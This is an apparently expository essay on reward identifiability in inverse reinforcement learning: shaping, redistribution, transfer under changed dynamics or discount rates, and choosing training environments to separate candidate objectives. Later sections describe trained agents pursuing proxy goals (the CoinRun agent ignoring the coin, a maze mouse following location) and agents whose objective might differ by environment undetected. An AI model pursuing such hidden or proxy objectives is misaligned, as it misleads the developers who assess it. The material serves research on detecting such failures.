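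Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards with a distance called STARC. Each reward is first replaced by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. STARC is half the straight-line distance between the two representatives. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite orders. It depends on the environment because the ranking of policies does.

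Their Theorem 52 covers every behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimality, the Boltzmann model, maximum entropy and anything else computed from a Q-function. If the new dynamics differ from the old for even one action in one state, some pair of rewards produces the same training data but has different optimal policies under the new dynamics. Theorem 53 makes the stronger claim that every equivalence class, whatever the true reward, contains pairs of rewards whose distance under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1, however small the change in dynamics.

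The proof uses a reward that is invisible in training. For the robot, one such reward is −1 for a parcel and 4 for a miss, which averages zero at a success rate of 80%. Adding k copies of it to the training reward gives 1 − k for a parcel and 4k for a miss. The reward for misses has k = 1, and the rewards of −6 and 28 have k = 7. All of these produce the same training behaviour. At a success rate of 95%, the invisible reward averages −0.75, so reaching is worth 0.95 − 0.75k. When k is 1,000, waiting is better by about 750, and when k is −1,000, reaching is better by about 750. Carrying on at the door is still better by 0.8 under both rewards, but this difference is too small to affect the ranking of policies much, so the two rankings are almost exactly reversed.

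The same argument applies to an assessor who is slightly wrong about the training dynamics. As with a change of gripper, a small error does damage only if the reward is extreme. But Skalse and Abate show that a reward inferred using the wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies, whether in the assumed environment, the real one or a third.

### Changing the discount rate

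The shaped reward that gives 1.8 for entering the corridor and nothing for the delivery has the same optimal policy as the training reward at the original discount rate of 0.9. At a discount rate of 0.4, a delivery one step away is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 at the door, so a robot with the training reward drops the parcel for a reward of 1. A robot with the shaped reward enters the corridor, because it gets 1.8 immediately.

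Shaping with a potential of X in the corridor works like a loan. It adds 0.9X to the reward for entering and takes X back one step later, which is the same amount after discounting at 0.9. At any other rate γ', the loan makes a profit or a loss, and carrying on is worth

$$2\gamma' + (0.9 - \gamma')X.$$

Early payment is the case X = 2. If X is large enough in magnitude, the second term outweighs the rest, however close γ' is to 0.9. Under the training reward, carrying on is still worth 1.78 at a rate of 0.89, compared with 1 for dropping the parcel. With X = −80, the robot would lose 72 on entering the corridor and gain 82 on delivery. Carrying on would then be worth 1.8 at the old rate but only 0.98 at the new one, so the robot would drop the parcel.

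Theorems 54 and 55 of Skalse and Abate generalise this to any behavioural model that shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where at least one state offers actions with different next-state probabilities. If the discount rate changes at all, some rewards that fit the same behaviour have different optimal policies, and every equivalence class again contains pairs of rewards whose distance approaches 1. The condition on the environment is mild, because without it the agent could never choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the discount rate would not matter.

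The discount rate might change because developers shorten a planner's horizon, or because they train one agent on a reward inferred from another. An agent might also have learned a different rate from the one its training algorithm uses. With the training reward, the robot carries on at any discount rate above 0.5, so optimal behaviour in training doesn't distinguish a robot that discounts at 0.9 from one that discounts at 0.6. If the developers move the hatch so that a delivery takes three steps instead of one, the first robot values the delivery at 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 and still carries on. The second values it at 0.43 and drops the parcel, although both robots have the same reward function.

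### When shaping survives new dynamics

Shaping is much safer than redistribution if the dynamics change and the discount rate doesn't. The shaping terms cancel along every path, so changing the paths' probabilities makes no difference. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking of lotteries over paths from a given state exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling.

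This holds only if the reward depends on the state the agent reaches after acting. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can include only the average of the shaping term under the training dynamics, which in effect builds the old transition probabilities into the reward.

Suppose a faulty door sometimes shuts in front of the robot, so that choosing to carry on ends the episode with probability q. The training reward gives nothing when this happens, so carrying on is worth 1.8(1 − q), which is less than the 1 for dropping the parcel once q exceeds 4/9. If the robot instead gets the 1.8 early, on reaching the corridor, it still needs the door to stay open, so it switches to dropping the parcel at the same value of q. If the 1.8 is for choosing to carry on, the robot receives it even when the door shuts, so it never switches.

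The door never shut in training, so we can't tell from the robot's training behaviour which version of early payment it has. The two versions differ only in the reward for a transition with probability zero, and this difference is a form of redistribution. Defining rewards only on states and actions therefore rules out redistribution, and Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. However, shaping can still cause the same problem.

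The table shows what the robot would choose under five objectives that share an optimal policy in training. The script objective rewards reaching and carrying on, whatever the outcome.

| Objective | Gripper works 95% of the time | Gripper works 40% of the time | Discount rate 0.4 | Door shuts half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Reach | Wait | Drop | Drop |
| Reward for misses | Wait | Reach | Drop | Drop |
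| Early payment for arriving in the corridor | Reach | Wait | Carry on | Drop |
| Early payment for choosing to carry on | Reach | Wait | Carry on | Carry on |
| Script | Reach | Reach | Carry on | Carry on |

No two rows are the same. These disagreements depend on changes in the environment that are large compared with the gaps between the robot's options. They don't require strange objectives, since every reward in the table lies between 0 and 4.

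### Rewards meant to transfer

IRL researchers have long hoped that a reward would carry over to new circumstances better than a policy does. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour trace this idea to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. Fu, Luo and Levine pursued it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method, AIRL, learns a reward-like function from demonstrations. According to Hao, van der Laan and colleagues in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AIRL was meant to transfer rewards when the dynamics change, rather than imitate the demonstrator's policy directly.

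Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later reported that such a method can guarantee exact transfer of a reward on states and actions to every possible dynamics only if the data determine the reward up to a constant, meaning one number added to every reward. In the never-ending tasks they study, a constant affects all policies equally. Behaviour in a single environment is not enough, because it doesn't determine shaping either. One remedy is to observe the agent in several environments. Another is to allow only rewards that depend on the current state, an approach they credit to Amin and colleagues (2017).

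Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can remove the ambiguity in some environments but not in all. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the demonstrator gets a reward of 0 in the first of two states and 1 in the second. In training, it lands in the first state 75% of the time whatever it does, so a reward of −1 in the second state explains its behaviour equally well. In a new environment where it is possible to stay in the second state, an agent with this inferred reward would tend to leave it.

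The delivery robot has the same problem even though its choices do matter. A reward on the current state can't explain why it reaches unless the model includes states for what happens next, such as "parcel in gripper" and "empty gripper". But then a reward in "parcel in gripper" fits the robot's behaviour no better than a reward four times as large in "empty gripper", so the ambiguity has moved from transitions to states. Skalse and colleagues add that an observer may have no data about such extra states, and that choosing the simpler kind of reward then amounts to assuming that outcomes don't matter to the agent.

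Like any restriction on the reward, assuming that it depends only on states helps only if the agent's objective satisfies the restriction. If the robot's real objective rewards the act of carrying on, an assessor who considers only rewards on states will mispredict what the robot does at the faulty door.

### When the new dynamics are close to the old

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that if the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones, a reward inferred from a single demonstrator leads to behaviour that is nearly optimal under the true reward. This seems at first to contradict Theorem 53.

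They call an inferred reward *ε-transferable* to some new dynamics if the policy that is optimal for it there falls at most ε short of the best achievable score under the true reward. The demonstrator and the new agent both maximise reward plus an entropy bonus or something similar. For one demonstrator, the bound is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta\right\}.$$

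Here ε̂ is the demonstrator's shortfall in training under the inferred reward, and D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class the assessor allows. The constants η and σ depend on the bonus, the environment and the reward class. The angle θ measures how much the change in dynamics affects shaping.

Each reward on states and actions is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The changes that shaping can make under the old transition probabilities form a subspace. The new dynamics have their own subspace, and θ is the largest angle between the two. Behaviour in training can't distinguish two rewards whose difference lies in the old subspace. In the new environment, the part of that difference that affects behaviour has length at most D sin θ, where D is the maximum length of the whole difference. The bound contains the square of D sin θ because, with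 an entropy bonus, a small error in the reward shifts the action probabilities only slightly away from their best values, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the error.

The angle is small when the dynamics are close:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|A|}}\;\lVert P - P' \rVert,$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and the last factor is a matrix norm of the change. The first factor is 9 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so "close" has a much stricter meaning for an agent that plans far ahead.

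In the faulty door example, if the robot is rewarded early, for choosing to carry on, it overvalues that choice by 1.8q relative to the training reward, where q is the probability that the door shuts. When the door shuts 1% of the time, the error is 0.018, much smaller than the gap of about 0.8 between the values of carrying on and dropping.

This result relies on several assumptions that the impossibility theorems don't make. The most obvious is that rewards depend only on states and actions, which excludes redistribution. This rules out an objective with −6 for a parcel and 28 for a miss, as well as an invisible reward for outcomes that training never produced.

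The reward class is also bounded. In the proofs of Theorems 53 and 55, the rewards grow without limit, so even a tiny change in the environment has a large effect. If the distance between rewards is at most D, the effect shrinks as the change gets smaller. A limit would do much the same for redistribution. Suppose the robot's rewards for a parcel and a miss both lie between 0 and 2 and average 0.8 at the old success rate. A miss can then be worth at most 1.5 more than a parcel, so reaching is worth at least 0.575 with the 95% gripper, and the robot still reaches.

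The entropy bonus matters just as much, because it lets an assessor infer the size of preferences from behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator is a perfectly optimal robot, and an assessor infers a reward with values between 0 and 2 that gives 1.799 for dropping the parcel instead of 1. Carrying on is worth 1.8, so this reward fits the robot's behaviour. If the door then shuts once in a thousand attempts, carrying on is worth 1.798 and dropping becomes optimal under the inferred reward, which loses about 0.8 under the true one. This very small change in the dynamics causes a large loss even though the rewards are bounded and depend only on states and actions. A demonstrator with an entropy bonus would have dropped the parcel almost half the time if the two options were so close, so the assessor could have ruled out the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to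 be difficult to obtain without such a bonus unless the assessor restricts the rewards in some other way.

They also assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. Otherwise the data might contain no information about a state that becomes important later.

STARC ignores the scale of rewards, so two rewards can be at distance 1 even when an agent that follows the wrong one would lose almost nothing in absolute terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead measure the loss itself and tolerate a small one. They cite their own earlier proof that exact transfer from one demonstrator is impossible, even for arbitrarily close dynamics, unless the assessor narrows the reward class.

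The positive result most plausibly covers an agent trained with an entropy bonus that the developers kept until the end of training. Even then, the guarantee weakens as the bonus shrinks and the agent becomes more deterministic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour concede that their constants tend to be large, so the inferred reward must fit the training behaviour extremely well before the bound is useful. The bound also requires that the agent's objective depends on outcomes only through states and actions, which no one can check from training behaviour.

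### Transfer with limited data

Hao and colleagues study a practical version of the problem. They assume that the demonstrator in a source environment maximises a reward, which depends on states and actions, plus an entropy-like bonus. The task is to use limited data from the source and target environments to find the best policy for the same reward in the target environment, where the dynamics, the discount rate and the weight of the bonus may all differ.

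An analyst can remove the ambiguity by picking an *anchor*, such as one action in each state, and fixing its reward by convention. The demonstrator's behaviour then determines all the other rewards. In the delivery robot's case, the analyst might fix the rewards for waiting at 0.5, for dropping at 1 and for delivering at 2. The robot's behaviour would then give 0 for carrying on, as in the training reward. If the analyst instead fixed the reward for delivering at 0, the same behaviour would give 1.8 for carrying on, so the reward would come before delivery. At a discount rate of 0.4, the first convention predicts that the robot drops the parcel, and the second predicts that it carries on. The choice of anchor is harmless when describing behaviour in the source environment, but in a new one it amounts to a claim about what the agent values. Hao and colleagues say they don't try to resolve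 the ambiguity and study only the statistical errors that arise once someone has chosen a reward.

The usual method estimates the reward first and then treats it as fixed when solving the target problem, so any error in the estimate carries over into the solution. Hao and colleagues propose doing both together, which removes the leading effect of that error. They tested the two methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The target environment differed in its clinical dynamics, discount rate and bonus weight. They used 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and 25,000 episodes from the target environment, and averaged the results over 10 datasets with 10 random seeds each.

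With the smallest bonus weight in the target environment, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy barely changed, falling from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method estimated the reward much less accurately than the usual method (an error of 18.6 versus 5.6), yet its policy was as good as the joint method's. So an accurate reward isn't necessary for good behaviour in a new environment, and a large error in the reward is weak evidence that behaviour will be bad. But these experiments measure estimation error around a reward that the analyst chose in advance, and don't test whether that reward was the right member of the equivalence class.

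Changing the weight α of the entropy bonus causes no identifiability problem if the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. Skalse and Abate's result for maximum-entropy policies holds for every α, so if two rewards produce the same policy as each other at one weight, they also do so at every other weight. Developers who know α in training can therefore predict how the robot will behave when they lower it, without knowing which compatible objective it has.

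### From possible to probable

The impossibility theorems show that if the dynamics or the discount rate changes, an agent could behave quite differently from what its training reward implies, but they don't give the probability that it will.

Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as essentially worst-case and sketch a probabilistic alternative. Suppose an assessor can name a set of objectives that contains the agent's real one with at least 95% probability. If every objective in the set that fits the training behaviour implies the same behaviour in the new environment, a prediction of that behaviour is right with at least 95% probability. For example, the assessor might be 95% sure that the robot's objective differs from the training reward only by redistribution, with the rewards for a parcel and a miss both between 0 and 2. Under every such objective, reaching is still the better choice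 with the 95% gripper, so the assessor could be 95% sure that the robot will reach. The assessor's confidence in the set can't come from the theorems and has to come from evidence about how training selects objectives.

### Agents that do not re-optimise

All these results compare policies that are optimal, or nearly optimal, for some objective in the new environment. They therefore concern an agent that knows about the change and works out how to respond, which many trained agents may not do.

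The robot that looks up its action in a table has no objective to re-optimise, so its choices stay the same whether the gripper gets better or worse or the door becomes faulty. Its row in the table of objectives would match the script's. For this robot, the recorded policy predicts behaviour in deployment better than any reward inferred from it. An assessor who reasoned from the training reward would wrongly expect the robot to wait when the gripper works only 40% of the time.

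A neural network can also keep its old behaviour after the upgrade, even if it contains nothing like a table. The robot can't see the gripper's success rate, and its episode ends after one reach. If its weights are fixed and it has no memory of earlier episodes, its input at the shelf is the same after the upgrade, so its action probabilities there can't change. Even a planner keeps reaching until someone updates its internal model of the gripper. The transfer theorems apply once the agent detects the change or is told about it, and acts on that information.

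If the developers keep training the robot on the original reward after fitting the 95% gripper, a robot that waits receives 0.5 per visit to the shelf when it could receive 0.95 by reaching. With enough exploration, the algorithm would push it back towards reaching, whichever objective it had before. The risk that the theorems describe is therefore greatest for an agent that can adapt its plans to new circumstances after the developers have stopped correcting it.

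## Choosing training environments that rule objectives out

Watching the delivery robot use both the old gripper, which picks up a parcel 80% of the time, and the better one would have shown an observer whether the robot prefers parcels or misses. When a change in deployment would make objectives that fit the same observed behavior lead to different actions, making that change before deployment can distinguish them.

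### Two grippers, two equations

Let x be the robot's reward for a parcel and y its reward for a miss. With the 80% gripper, reaching is worth 0.8, so

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8.$$

The training reward (x = 1, y = 0) satisfies this equation, and so does the reward for misses (x = 0, y = 4). Suppose the observer also watches the robot use a gripper that works 50% of the time, and finds that reaching is then worth 0.5:

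$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5.$$

Only x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy both equations. Under the reward for misses, reaching with the second gripper would be worth 2. Each gripper adds one equation, so if a reach could also crush the parcel, the observer would need a third, suitably different gripper.

A measurement error matters more when the grippers are more alike. If the observer measures 0.51 instead of 0.5 with the 50% gripper, the solution becomes x = 0.993 and y = 0.027. If that gripper worked 79% of the time and the observer measured 0.80 instead of 0.79, the solution would be x = 0.8 and y = 0.8, and the robot would appear not to care whether it gets a parcel. The same error of 0.01 would shift y by 0.8 rather than 0.027.

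This method requires knowing the value of reaching. If the robot is Boltzmann, an observer can infer the difference in value between reaching and waiting from how often it reaches. Since waiting is known to give 0.5, the observer can then calculate the value of reaching. With β = 5, the robot reaches on 82% of its visits with the 80% gripper and on half of them with the 50% gripper. A strictly optimal policy shows only which action the robot prefers, so if it always reaches with the 80% gripper, the observer learns only that 0.8x + 0.2y is at least 0.5.

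### Recovering values from optimal choices

Observers can work out the values of a strictly optimal agent by watching it in enough environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity about an agent's rewards into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of units, such as multiplying every reward by 10 or adding 3 to all of them, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer used.

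They prove that an observer who can set any transition probabilities can eliminate the experimental kind. Their method assumes that the reward depends only on the state:

1. Give the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Keep the preferred states and repeat until one is left. This is the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
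2. For every other state, give the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. If the agent prefers the gamble, make it less attractive; if not, make it more attractive. Halve the remaining range for α each time.

With 100 states, the observer needs seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and ten more to place all the others to within a thousandth of the range between those two. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

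The robot already faces such a gamble at the shelf, because reaching leads to a parcel or a miss while waiting gives a fixed reward. As the gripper improves, a robot with the training reward switches from waiting to reaching at a success rate of 50%, so the value of waiting must be halfway between the values of a miss and a parcel. A robot with the reward for misses switches from reaching to waiting at 87.5%. A robot that follows the script of reaching and carrying on never switches.

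Few experimenters can freely set transition probabilities. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions, whatever the agent does. They tested this in 10 × 10 mazes in which the observer could only place walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. An agent heading for the best square may pass through a lesser one, and an observer can't tell from a single maze whether it did so on purpose. The researchers tried 100 mazes and many settings of the inference method, but even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

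### When two environments are enough

Agents with an entropy bonus show how strongly they prefer one action to another, so observers need far fewer environments. Cao and colleagues consider two such agents with different discount rates or sufficiently different dynamics. They prove that if one reward on states and actions fits both policies, the policies determine that reward up to a constant.

In a single environment, the policy determines the reward except for a free function v of states. The second environment gives another equation for the same reward, with its own function. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the reward:

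$$\alpha \log\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = \Big(v_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]\Big) - \Big(v_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]\Big)$$

Each action in each state gives one equation, and the two functions are the only unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

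Observing the robot's choice at the door under two discount rates can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour under one. Let b be its reward for dropping the parcel, c for carrying on and d for delivering. At a discount rate of 0.9, its behaviour reveals that carrying on is worth 0.8 more than dropping the parcel, so c + 0.9d − b = 0.8. At 0.4, a robot with the training reward has a gap of c + 0.4d − b = −0.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5d = 1, so a delivery is worth 2. Under early payment (c = 1.8, d = 0), the gap is 0.8 at both rates. With β = 5, the robot carries on 27% of the time at the lower rate under the training reward and 98% of the time under early payment.

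*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the condition that a computer can easily check. It puts the coefficients of the equations above into a matrix and computes the matrix's rank, the number of independent constraints it contains. Two environments with n states identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in the paper's tasks, which never end. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as identification requires. Two versions of a 10 × 10 grid also passed, with the agent moving at random 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

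These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, environments with the same discount rate cannot rule out potential shaping, however much their dynamics differ. Changing the discount rate rules out potential shaping but not successor redistribution, which only new dynamics can rule out. The robot's developers would therefore have to vary both the discount rate and the dynamics.

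Rolland and colleagues also describe a case in which no number of environments is enough. An *exogenous variable* is a part of the state that the agent's actions never affect, such as the weather. An agent with a reward for sunshine would behave the same without it. The delivery robot has no control over whether an episode starts at the shelf or the door, so this variable is exogenous too. Adding 10 to every reward in episodes that start at the shelf would change none of the robot's choices, so we can't tell from those choices whether it prefers to start there. This does no harm unless the robot later gains some influence over where it starts.

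An assessor often needs only to predict behaviour in one new environment, not to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for such predictions. Every reward that fits the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in the new one if and only if watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this in a grid world where the wind was an exogenous variable. After four demonstrators, each with a different wind pattern, more demonstrators added no information, and the inferred reward produced the optimal policy under a pattern that none of them had faced. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments were enough to predict behaviour under far more volatile economic shocks, although they did not identify the reward.

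### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition is a yes-or-no test that assumes exact data. A 79% gripper and an 80% gripper differ enough to pass it, but a tiny measurement error makes the result useless. Cao and colleagues warned of this problem, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an angle to measure it.

For each environment, the changes that shaping can make to the reward form a subspace. The subspaces for two environments intersect only in the constant rewards, which have no effect in either environment. Each demonstrator's behaviour shows that the error in the inferred reward lies close to the subspace for that demonstrator's environment. If the angle between the subspaces is large, an error close to both must be nearly constant, but if the angle is small, it can be close to both and still be far from constant.

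The opening of the book is the *second principal angle*, θ₂. The first principal angle is always zero because the pages share the spine, and the second is the smallest angle between them once the spine is set aside. Suppose each demonstrator falls at most ε̂ short of the best achievable score under the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any other dynamics, the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward then falls short under the true reward by at most

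$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where η and σ have the same meaning as in their bound for nearby dynamics. That bound requires a small angle between the old environment and the new one, whereas this one requires a large angle between the two observed environments. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

They illustrate the danger by extending their two-state example, in which a penalty in the second state explains the demonstrator's behaviour as well as the true reward does. They add a second environment in which one action changes the odds very slightly. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is, yet the penalty still explains both demonstrators almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state, an agent that follows the penalty gets only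 about half the true reward that the best policy gets.

The angle also predicted the experimental results. The reward was inferred from two demonstrators in a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and was then used under a south wind. Stronger winds made the two demonstrators' environments more different, and the reward transferred better. With the standard entropy bonus, however, the bound grows exponentially as the bonus shrinks, so two very different environments may still be of little use for an agent that almost always takes its best action.

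Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so the choice of which environments to try first also matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly choose the environment where a demonstration should add the most information. After the warm-up, their guarantee on transfer within the available set improves in proportion to the number of demonstrations and doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how much data is collected, because some aspects of the reward may affect behaviour there but not in any of the available environments.

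In their experiments on 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any of its goals. An agent with an entropy bonus wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. In another experiment, with ten varied environments and 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with cycling and 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment. When all the available environments revealed the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference.

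### One reward or several

All these theorems assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. This is reasonable for a mouse, which still likes cheese after someone moves a wall in its maze. Whether it holds for a trained agent is an open question, because a network that recognises its environment can pursue a different objective in each one.

Suppose the robot works in a north building with the 80% gripper and a south building with the 50% gripper. In the north it wants parcels (x = 1, y = 0), and in the south it wants misses (x = 0, y = 1). Reaching is then worth 0.8 in the north and 0.5 in the south, as under the training reward. An observer who assumed a single reward would solve the two equations, get x = 1 and y = 0, and not detect the different objective in the south. Without that assumption, the two equations contain four unknowns, and every further building adds one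 equation and two unknowns.

A single reward function that depends on both the building and the outcome can describe this robot. So the assumption of a shared reward is informative only if it excludes such functions. Training doesn't exclude them when the network's inputs show which building the robot is in.

Hiding the building from the robot would not fully solve the problem. The theorems require an agent that adapts to each gripper. Such an agent has to know which gripper it has, and it could use that information to switch objectives. A robot that couldn't tell the grippers apart would reach equally often with both, so we would learn nothing new from the second gripper.

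A larger problem would often expose the inconsistency. In Rolland's random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, two policies give 90 equations. Finding the unknowns takes 35 of them, and the other 55 serve as consistency checks. If an agent fails these checks, no single reward on states and actions explains its behaviour in both environments. Its objective could depend on the environment, or the assessor could have the wrong behavioural model.

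More environments help in training too, but not in the same way as in IRL, where each one adds an equation about a fixed reward. Each training environment penalises objectives that lead to bad choices there, because an agent that makes those choices collects less training reward. Any behaviour that scores well in every environment can survive training, whether or not a single objective explains it.

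The penalty for a wrong choice is also smallest in the environments that would narrow down the objective most. If the robot trains with grippers that work 40% and 80% of the time, it learns to wait with the first and reach with the second. This behavior is consistent with any objective that would make it switch at a success rate between those two. Grippers that work 49% and 51% of the time would locate the switch much more precisely, but the penalty for choosing wrongly with either is only 0.01 per visit, so training has little effect on that choice.

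### CoinRun

In the best-known experiment on this problem, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the level. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

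Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 test levels, their trained agent got the coin 59.1% of the time. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.5% of the time, so the agent probably picked up most of its coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the agent did slightly better than the program because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

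Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. With just 2% of such levels, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. These levels helped because they separated the coin from the end of the level. The variety in layout and difficulty among the original 100,000 levels hadn't helped, because the coin was always at the end.

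A small separation between objectives isn't always enough to rule one out. In a maze game by the same researchers, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was at first always in the upper right corner. The researchers then varied its position within a gradually larger region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

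The CoinRun agent learned the wrong objective, but its training behavior left that objective ambiguous because going right and going to the wall were the same thing. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But its critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same levels, so anyone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have mispredicted its behavior.

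Armstrong and colleagues tried to list the compatible objectives. Their proprietary algorithm compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels that carried no reward information. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person chose between them by looking at example images, and an agent trained on the chosen reward got the coin 71.7% of the time. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it 65.4% of the time. The person's single answer was useful because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two.

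### Training where the agent does worst

The CoinRun researchers knew which feature to vary, but developers often won't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether training can find the informative levels automatically. They use the agent's *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the agent's own return there. Standard training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution minimises the average regret. *Minimax-regret* training minimises the worst-case regret by training the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which searches for those where the agent's regret is high.

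When the delivery hatch jams in one training episode in a thousand, a robot whose objective is to enter the corridor loses too little for the loss to be detected in most training runs. If the adversary chooses only episodes with a jammed hatch, the robot loses an average of 0.5 per episode, which is much easier to detect.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of minimax regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average in any deployment that uses only those levels. This holds even if the agent has different objectives in different levels, or no objective at all, but it covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

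Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games with a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and only chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible worked well, but this wasted time in the test levels, where keys were plentiful. The researchers varied how often training levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, with rates ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

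With standard training, the agent followed the proxy in the corner and key games until the separating levels made up about 10% of the total. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner game. The strongest combination used an adversary that could edit levels and calculated the best achievable return exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

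Developers usually can't calculate that return, so in practice they have to estimate it, for example from the agent's best result so far in the level. This failed in the key game because the agent rarely did well in the separating levels by chance, so its best result there was low and its estimated regret was small. The level-editing adversary then did worse than standard training. If there were no separating levels at the start, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create them.

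Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the levels the adversary finds. Those levels are often unusual situations, where developers are most likely to have made a mistake in the reward. If they have, training more on them would reinforce the mistake.

### What to vary, and how to test for a switch

Varying the features of the environment that separate plausible objectives is more useful than varying many features. Developers can list the objectives that fit the current training behaviour and, for each one, look for a change to the environment that would make an agent pursuing it lose a lot of the training reward. The table applies this method to the robot, assuming the robot knows about each change. Losses are per visit to the shelf or the door.

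| Change in training | Best choice under the training reward | Some objectives it penalises | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper works 10% of the time | Wait | Reward for misses, script | 0.4 |
| Hatch is jammed | Drop | Corridor reward, script | 1 |
| Door shuts on 90% of attempts to carry on | Drop | Early payment for choosing to carry on, corridor reward, script | 0.82 |
| Discount rate of 0.1 | Drop | Both kinds of early payment, corridor reward, script | 0.8 |

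The changes are deliberately large. If the gripper worked 40% of the time, the script would lose only 0.1 per visit, which might be too little for training to correct. The changes also have to be frequent enough to matter. In the experiments, the share of separating levels that was enough ranged from well under 1% to about 10%, depending on the task and the training method.

None of these changes would reliably expose an objective that depends on the environment, because the robot could learn a separate rule for each. To expose one, the developers would have to change the dynamics and the surroundings separately. In the example of the two buildings, they could install the 80% gripper in the south building and tell the robot the gripper's success rate. This would tell apart two objectives that the original environments couldn't distinguish. If the robot's objective rewards parcels everywhere,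 reaching is worth 0.8 in the south, and with β = 5 the robot reaches 82% of the time. If it rewards misses in the south, reaching is worth 0.2 there, and the robot reaches 18% of the time.

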